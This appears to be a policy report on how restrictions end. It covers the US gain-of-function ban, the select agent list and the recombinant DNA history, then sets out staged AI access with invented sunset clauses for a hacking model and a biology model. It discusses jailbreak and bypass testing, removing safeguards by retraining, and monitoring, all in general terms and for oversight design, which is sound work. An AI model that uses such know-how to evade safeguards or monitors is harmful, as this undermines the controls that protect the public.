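Trump's order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy. Two days later, NIH announced that it would stop accepting applications for such work (NIH's *Implementation Update*). In June, the agency gave researchers until the end of the month to report any project that might meet the new definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

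The 120 days ran out on 2 September 2025, but the new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The suspension continued until officials produced a replacement, so their delay prolonged it. A deadline for writing new rules should therefore come with a default that takes effect if the deadline is missed.

### The ban of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work with a biological agent, such as a virus or bacterium, that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also do serious harm to society:

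1. making the agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it survive longer or spread more easily
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. It mostly excludes purely computational work, even using software to design new pathogens, but the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

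If a project might produce one of the seven outcomes, a single independent body must confirm that it falls outside the ban. The 2017 panel could recommend funding a dangerous experiment if the likely benefits justified the risk. Under the new policy, researchers must normally change such an experiment until it no longer meets the government's definition of dangerous.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, defends the policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones.

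The 2025 suspension will end once agencies have published their guidance and the new review body exists, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The body was due within 90 days, by 18 October 2026. The policy gives two different deadlines for the guidance, 120 days (17 November 2026) in one place and 180 days (16 January 2027) in another.

In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks regulatory changes, still told institutions to watch for the guidance and listed the flagged projects as paused. By early December there was no public sign that the review body existed.

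Anyone can check whether a document has been published or a committee exists, and most AI access terms don't offer such a check. But these conditions measure only the government's progress on its own administrative work. A researcher with a harmless project can do nothing to end the restriction sooner, and officials face no penalty for being late. The satellite licensing rule handles this better because it gives applicants a 60-day default.

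The ban will remain after the suspension ends. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years, but the policy has no expiry date and continues if the office does nothing.

### The select agent list

The United States also controls who may hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, whatever they plan to do with them. Laboratories must register with the government before keeping anything on the "select agent" list, and their workers must pass security checks.

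A 2002 law requires the health and agriculture departments to review the list at least every two years. For agents that threaten people, officials must consider how much harm the agent does, how easily it spreads, and whether effective treatments and vaccines exist. A new vaccine can therefore be a reason to take a pathogen off the list, so the law contains a version of the "defenders prepared" condition.

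The reviews removed more than a dozen agents in 2012, many of them animal diseases, and another five in January 2025. The most dangerous remaining agents were moved in 2012 into a new category with stricter security. The list once had 82 entries and now has 63, even though officials have also added some, including the original SARS virus.

Removal can be slow even when officials favour it. In January 2016 the departments proposed removing several agents from the list, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and cause a long but rarely fatal fever in people. The rules made it very expensive to test *Brucella* vaccines on large animals such as cattle and bison. A year later, after public comments, they dropped the proposal. They removed the three species nine years after first proposing to do so.

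The two-year rule guarantees a review but not a decision, so an agent stays on the list until someone completes its removal. The July 2026 policy does not change these rules.

### Why the recombinant DNA rules loosened

The simplest explanation is that recombinant DNA turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared, while a flu virus that spreads easily and kills many of its victims would be as dangerous as people fear. But scientists had to show that most recombinant DNA work was safe, and someone had to change the rules.

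| Restriction | Stated end | Who could loosen it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause (1974) | Hazards better evaluated or spread prevented | The scientists themselves | Over in seven months |
| NIH Guidelines (1976) | None, but a procedure for revision from 1978 | NIH, after a public committee vote | About four-fifths of experiments exempt by 1981 |
| H5N1 pause (2012) | 60 days | The scientists themselves, in practice after governments had acted | Over in 369 days |
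| Gain-of-function funding pause (2014) | A new review process | The White House and funding agencies | Case-by-case review after 38 months, a ban in 2026 |
| Select agent list | None, but a review every two years | Two government departments | About a quarter shorter |

Evidence of safety was unusually easy to get for recombinant DNA. Most of the field used one strain of bacteria, so a few tests of that strain could justify exempting thousands of experiments. Gain-of-function projects use many different pathogens, and a successful experiment may itself show that the modified pathogen is dangerous, as the ferret studies did.

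A good safety record can't settle the matter either. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that one laboratory working for a year on a deadly, highly transmissible flu virus has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ten laboratories would have to work for about 3,000 years without starting a pandemic to show with 95% confidence that the true chance is below 1 in 10,000 per laboratory per year.

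Fouchier replied that such an outbreak would happen less than once in billions of years in a laboratory like the one in Rotterdam. The two sides' estimates therefore differed by a factor of at least 100,000. The government paid for a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, but it didn't end the disagreement.

NIH could also change the recombinant DNA rules itself. It could publish a proposal, hold a meeting and exempt a class of experiments within months. By contrast, the panel created in 2017 could judge individual projects but could not change which kinds of project needed review. The 2026 review body has the same limit, so if its members keep finding that one type of experiment is harmless, they can only recommend that the government change the definition.

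Stated criteria for ending restrictions probably mattered less than a procedure for revising the rules. NIH loosened the 1976 Guidelines quickly even though, unlike the 1974 letter, they had no end condition. The select agent law has sensible criteria and a fixed timetable, yet the list has shrunk slowly. NIH revised its Guidelines often because researchers could propose a change and get a public vote on it.

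Those researchers also had allies in industry, because by the late 1970s companies wanted to use bacteria to make insulin, growth hormone and interferon. Talbot describes intense press interest in such products. As with encryption, commercial demand made it easier to end a restriction that was losing its justification. Gain-of-function research has no comparable commercial support, since its main product is knowledge about future outbreaks.

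Rules could be loosened even when the public was afraid. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work at the two higher containment levels at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the issue. The board included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business, and no member knew anything about the subject beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977.

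No accident had confirmed people's fears about recombinant DNA, but the 2014 accidents made officials distrust laboratories, and the COVID-19 pandemic made that distrust a political issue. Some people believe the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to infected animals. Because the question is unsettled, no test result could reassure people who blame the research for the pandemic. Senator Rand Paul had sought tighter control of such research for years and praised the 2025 suspension.

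There are too few cases to tell how much each of these factors mattered. The recombinant DNA case had easily gathered evidence, an active committee, commercial backing and no disaster all at once. The select agent list is the most useful comparison because its pathogens are dangerous, yet regular reviews removed some of them. This suggests that a review procedure helps loosen restrictions even without strong evidence of safety, but much more slowly.

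### Should some controls be permanent?

A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can spread worldwide, and nobody can recall it. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that the flu work they studied would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths a year per laboratory. Even if the true figure were a hundredth of their lowest estimate, the work would have to be very valuable to justify 20 expected deaths a year from a single laboratory.

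If a second laboratory makes the same virus, the chance of an accident goes up. It would therefore be a mistake for controls on physical experiments to expire once substitutes are available, although this can still make sense for controls on published information. Better vaccines and safer laboratories would be better reasons to relax the rules on experiments.

Critics of the 2026 policy mostly accept that some experiments are too dangerous, but object to how much the ban might cover. Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control, thinks the policy could be both too permissive and too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. In the same account, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, objects that the policy is meant to discourage all research into infectious disease.

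The existing suspension partly supports this fear. It had paused 40 projects since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Scientists who study tuberculosis drugs often grow resistant bacteria to learn how a drug works, and the banned outcomes include "making it resist treatment." Adapting a human virus to mice changes which hosts it infects, so projects like the MERS studies that NIH exempted after 2014 could now need review again.

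The policy limits the ban to work that could do serious harm to society, so many of these projects should fall outside it. But researchers have to judge whether their work is banned before they apply for funding. If they fail to recognise and report banned work, they and their institution may lose their funding for up to five years. They face no such penalty for reporting a harmless project or choosing a different subject, so cautious researchers will probably do one or the other.

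The American Society for Microbiology argues that the ban will weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather the government spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. That would reduce accidents but do little to stop someone from deliberately misusing a published method.

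There is no public estimate of how many accidents the 2014 pause or the 2025 suspension prevented, or of how many useful studies they stopped. This uncertainty favours keeping the ban on experiments that could start a pandemic, because a single mistake could outweigh decades of benefits, but it is a poor reason to make tuberculosis projects wait for a committee.

NIH's treatment of E. coli K-12 suggests that the government could keep its ban on the few most dangerous outcomes while exempting named classes of work once tests or experience show that the risk is low. One such class could be selecting drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria under standard containment. Researchers could propose further exemptions and get a public decision within a fixed time. AI developers could likewise exempt named kinds of request from the broad biology filters on their public models.

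The new review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations. That will show how often it objects to a project, but not how many researchers never applied. To find that out, NIH could compare the change in the number of applications after May 2025 in affected fields with the change in similar fields that the policy doesn't cover.

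## Lifting a restriction in stages, with two worked clauses

A developer that hosts a model can lift a restriction one group at a time and return to the previous stage if something goes wrong. The cautious order is to admit more partners, then verified applicants, then the general public with safeguards, and to loosen the safeguards last. Publishing the weights needs a separate decision, because nobody can recall them.

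In 2026 Anthropic used a different order, releasing Fable 5 to the public four months before security organisations could apply for Mythos models. This can work if users can't get around the public version's filters, but a few thousand identified users are easier to monitor than the general public.

*Asymmetry by Design* offers developers three approaches to cyber abilities: "promote access", "manage access" and "deny by default". Lifting a restriction in stages means moving an ability from "deny by default" towards "promote access".

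### Evidence, minimum times and reversals

Every time and pass mark in this table is a choice.

| Step | Evidence needed first | Minimum time at the previous stage | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More partners | Newcomers pass a security check, and existing partners have had no unexplained leak | 30 days | A leak: suspend that partner and admit nobody until the developer finds the cause |
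| Verified applicants | None of 100 false applications succeeds, and monitors catch 90% of test attacks within a day | 60 days | An approved user joins an attack: close the account, and halt approvals if the checks failed |
| General use with safeguards | One version of the safeguards passes the tests of effort, repair speed, refusals and verification | 90 days | A jailbreak gives more help than a named public model: block that kind of request |
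| Looser safeguards | The ability has a substitute, or a narrower filter stops as much misuse in a side-by-side test | 30 days | Misuse rises after the change: restore the old filter |
| Open weights | Attackers already have an equivalent of the model without its safeguards, or defenders are ready for it | None; a named person decides publicly | Nothing can |

For open-weight models, Toh and Jain say the test that matters is whether safeguards still work after someone deliberately retrains the model to remove them. They add that a developer's evaluation of the original model doesn't apply to modified copies.

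The best evidence for a partner stage comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compares large American firms that had Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that couldn't get it. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Attackers had been exploiting 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms.

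However, Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws when comparing the same firms with large firms outside China. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit falls if firms disclose more and attackers exploit as many as before, so a lower share isn't evidence of fewer attacks. Mosk also couldn't tell whether users installed the fixes. The study supports admitting more partners but doesn't show how long the partner stage should last.

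Theoretical work doesn't establish how long restricted access should last either. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release as a game and finds that defenders benefit when they have the new model and attackers are a generation behind. Giving it to both sides at once, or to neither, doesn't create that gap. In Commey's model, the best window at illustrative settings is 1.72 years, but that is close to the two-year maximum the model allowed, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation.

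### Reversal rules

The Commerce Department's open-ended option to reimpose its June controls on Anthropic is a good example of what to avoid. Spencer Fane points out that the department's letter did not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Restarting a waiting period after every incident can be almost as bad. Suppose a developer must go 90 days without an incident before it can widen access, and incidents occur at random, once every 60 days on average. The expected wait is (e^(90/60) − 1) × 60, or about 209 days. If better monitoring then finds twice as many incidents, the expected wait rises to about 573 days, even though the model is no more dangerous.

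A reversal rule is less likely to become a standing excuse if it does the following:

1. names the event that triggers it and an outsider who must confirm the event
2. limits the response to the users or kind of request involved
3. lapses after a fixed time, such as 21 days, unless the developer publishes new evidence
4. leaves the restriction's final date unchanged
5. bars the developer from citing the same event twice

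Twenty-one days is a choice, but a realistic one, since Anthropic trained and released a new filter within 18 days in June.

People who lose access also need a way to object. Under the satellite licensing rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company has 21 days to appeal a licence condition or a missed decision deadline. But it can't appeal if the matter involves the conduct of military or foreign affairs. That exception could easily have covered the June order.

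### Duties that outlast the restriction

Lifting a restriction often leaves smaller duties in place. In June, Anthropic promised the US government early access to important new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. It gave no end date for any of them.

Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for its strongest models has a specific reason. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. But Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under this rule, has no test for when a model should leave the list. In November the list still included Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though each already had two successors.

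Anthropic softened the rule in September after consulting a group representing major financial institutions, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. Large customers can get terms changed this way, but small ones mostly can't, so the terms should state from the start when each duty ends. The endings below are this report's own choices.

| Duty | Reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
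| Keeping users' data | To find attacks spread over many requests | When an open-weight model matches the restricted one on the named tasks |
| Early government access | To test a model before release | For each model, after 30 days or on release, whichever comes first |
| Reports of misuse | To warn other possible victims | After two years, unless published figures show that the reports led to action |
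| Nationality checks | To comply with an export order | When the order ends, with the documents deleted within 30 days |

Nationality checks need particular care because another order like the one in June might push developers to collect identity documents from everyone, and those records could easily outlast the order.

### Published templates

No AI developer has published a complete sunset clause, but two documents supply useful parts. One is the release memorandum that Commey proposes. It would contain:

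- the period the decision covers
- the groups it affects, and each group's chance of getting the capability with and without the restriction
- the evidence for how well each group can turn the capability into attacks or protection
- the events that would reopen the decision

Commey lists four such events: new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, proof that someone has removed a model's safeguards, and failure to deliver promised protections. New foreign weights usually weaken the case for a restriction, while failed safeguards can strengthen it, so a review should be able to lift the restriction or keep it. The memorandum has no default on expiry, so a drafter has to add one.

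The satellite rule, the other document, requires officials to consider whether a condition "would be effective against the risk". The AI access terms of 2026 lack this requirement, and the biology clause below adds it as a yearly check.

### A clause for a hacking model

Tern-1 is an invented model that writes working exploits. Bold type marks each threshold as a choice that another drafter could make differently.

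1. **Ability.** From 1 March 2027, only partners and verified applicants may use Tern-1 to write working exploits. The restriction covers no other ability.
2. **Reason.** Criminals have no equivalent tool, and defenders need time to install repairs.
3. **Term.** The restriction lapses after **90 days**, on 30 May, unless the developer renews it.
4. **Renewal.** The developer may renew once, for **90 days**. At least **14 days** before expiry, it must publish its reasons and the latest results under items 5 and 6. Otherwise it can't renew.
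5. **Substitute test.** Every **60 days**, an outside tester gives Tern-1 and the best open-weight model the same **100** exploit tasks and spends **$50,000** on each model. The open model is a substitute if it completes at least **80%** as many tasks as Tern-1. The tester must also run the test within **21 days** of receiving credible evidence of a substitute.
6. **Repair target.** On 1 March the developer gives an outside surveyor a confidential list of serious flaws that Tern-1 has found. Every **30 days**, the surveyor checks **400** organisations and publishes the share of vulnerable systems that they have repaired. The target is **60%**.
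7. **End.** The restriction ends **14 days** after the tester reports a substitute or the surveyor reports that organisations have met the repair target. It ends on **28 August 2027** at the latest. Anyone may then write exploits with Tern-1 on the developer's servers, but the developer may still block plainly criminal requests and close abusive accounts.
8. **Reversal.** If an outside tester confirms that Tern-1 gave an attacker help that no other public model could give, the developer may block that kind of request for up to **21 days**. It may not cite the same attack again.
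9. **Successors.** A new version doesn't restart the term. The developer may restrict it only for tasks that Tern-1 couldn't do.
10. **Leftover duty.** The developer may keep users' data for **30 days** at a time, until **28 February 2028**.
11. **Weights.** These terms don't authorise anyone to publish the weights.

The 90-day term follows the software industry's convention for disclosing flaws, which Landolt and colleagues describe as 90 days with a possible 30-day extension. Two terms last about six months, which is within the four to seven months that most estimates give for the lag in cyber abilities.

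The table applies the clause to two invented years. In the good year, organisations repair systems at a constant rate of 2.5 a year, Commey's illustrative figure. In the bad year, the rate is 1.1, the highest that Glasswing's open-source record suggests.

| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Systems repaired by day 60 | 34% | 17% |
| Tasks completed on day 60, open model against Tern-1 | 24 against 60 (40%) | 24 against 60 (40%) |
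| Developer's decision before day 90 | Renews | Renews |
| Tasks completed on day 120 | 33 against 60 (55%) | 33 against 60 (55%) |
| Systems repaired by day 150 | 64%, above the target | 36% |
| End of the restriction | 12 August | 28 August |
| Systems still vulnerable at the end | 33% | 58% |
| October | No serious misuse | One confirmed attack and a 21-day block |

In the bad year, casual attackers get a strong new tool while most of the listed systems are still vulnerable and no open model comes close to Tern-1. Another 90 days would raise the repaired share only from 42% to 56%, still below the target, so paying for faster repairs would probably do more good than a longer restriction. A drafter who can't accept this outcome could require a public decision on the final date, but then the restriction might never end.

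If an open model had passed the test on day 120, the restriction would have ended on day 134 with about two thirds of the systems vulnerable. Keeping it longer would still have hindered attackers who couldn't run the open model, but not the better-equipped ones.

The thresholds also have to be set so that the repair target can be met before the final date. Even at the faster rate, organisations would need 235 days to repair 80% of the systems, so with that target the final date would always come first and the repair survey would have no effect.

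A final date also makes it easy to check whether a promise was kept. When most of the temporary satellite conditions ended on schedule, NOAA's administrator, Rick Spinrad, could say "three years later, we lifted them" (ExecutiveGov).

### A clause for a biology model

In Commey's simulations, lasting control does best when misuse is severe and attackers are slow to find substitutes. It was the best policy in 38% of the cases in the quarter of simulations where casual misuse was most harmful, compared with 2.5% in the quarter where it was least harmful. These shares depend on Commey's assumptions and aren't probabilities, but they support treating biology differently if the danger is as great as people fear.

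Alder-1 is another invented model, and bold type again marks the choices.

1. **Ability.** Only verified researchers with an approved project may get detailed help from Alder-1 with making a listed pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. The restriction covers no other biology.
2. **Review.** Each **1 March**, a panel of **five** people independent of the developer begins a review. It publishes a reasoned decision on each restricted ability by **30 April**.
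3. **Default.** If the panel doesn't act, the restriction continues. Until it does act, the developer may not restrict any further abilities, and the panel's chair must explain the delay publicly.
4. **Yearly proof.** The developer pays for an outside trial on a safe stand-in task. One group of **150** trained biologists uses Alder-1 without filters, and a similar group uses the best public tools. The 95% range for the difference in success rates must lie entirely above **5 percentage points**. Outside testers must also fail to get restricted help from the public version in **500 hours**.
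5. **Failure.** If either test fails, the developer publishes the result and repairs any bypass within **30 days**. If the trial fails, an outsider repeats it within **six months** with **300** people in each group.
6. **Relaxation.** The panel may lift the restriction on an ability only if the top of the 95% range is below **10 percentage points**, DNA sellers catch **95%** of disguised test orders, and **four** of its members agree.
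7. **Applicants.** The developer answers each application within **30 days**. If it doesn't, the applicant may ask the panel to decide.
8. **No automatic release.** No date or test result ends the restriction without a panel decision, and these terms don't authorise anyone to publish the weights.

| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with Alder-1 | 51 of 150 (34%) | 24 of 150 (16%) |
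| Successes with public tools | 18 of 150 (12%) | 20 of 150 (13%) |
| Difference and 95% range | 22 points (13 to 31) | 3 points (−5 to 11) |
| Bypass tests | No restricted help in 500 hours | Restricted help after 40 hours |
| Disguised DNA orders caught | 90% | 88% |
| Result | The restriction works and continues | The restriction fails both tests but continues |

In the good year, Alder-1 without the filters would clearly help people do more than they can with public tools, and the filters block that help. In the bad year, the filters let some help through, and the trial is too small to show whether they block anything important.

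Suppose the larger trial finds 45 successes in 300 with Alder-1 and 41 in 300 with public tools. The 95% range for the difference is then −4 to 7 percentage points, which is low enough for the panel to consider lifting the restriction. But the panel still can't lift it, because DNA sellers catch too few test orders. Researchers may find this frustrating, but they can see exactly what has to improve.

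The clause fixes the trial's size because otherwise a developer that wanted to keep the restriction could run small, inconclusive trials every year.

### Warning signs of ossification

The length of each period is a choice. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so an outsider should ask for it before concluding that a restriction has ossified.

| Warning sign | What an outsider can observe | Possible innocent explanation |
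|---|---|---|
| Missed reviews | Nobody publishes a decision within 14 days of the review date | An emergency, with a new date already announced |
| Changed reasons | The developer's current reason differs from its original one | A new danger, with published evidence |
| Secret criteria | Refused applicants can't learn which rule they failed | Only the test questions are secret |
| A partner list that stops growing | No new organisation joins for six months while applicants wait | None of those waiting meets the published rules |
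| Substitutes in open use | Security reports describe attackers doing the restricted task with an open model | The open model manages only easier versions of the task |
| Restarted clocks | A new model gets the same restriction without a new test | The new model can do something its predecessor couldn't |

Some of these signs were already present in 2026. For example, the US government kept its criteria for approving organisations secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warned that a process based on White House discretion could become permanent. Mosk notes that Anthropic didn't name the roughly 150 organisations it added in June. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the partner list is growing unless the company publishes totals.

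A missed review is the easiest sign to check, but only if the terms include a review date. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI set one for its cyber programme, so this check can't be applied to either.
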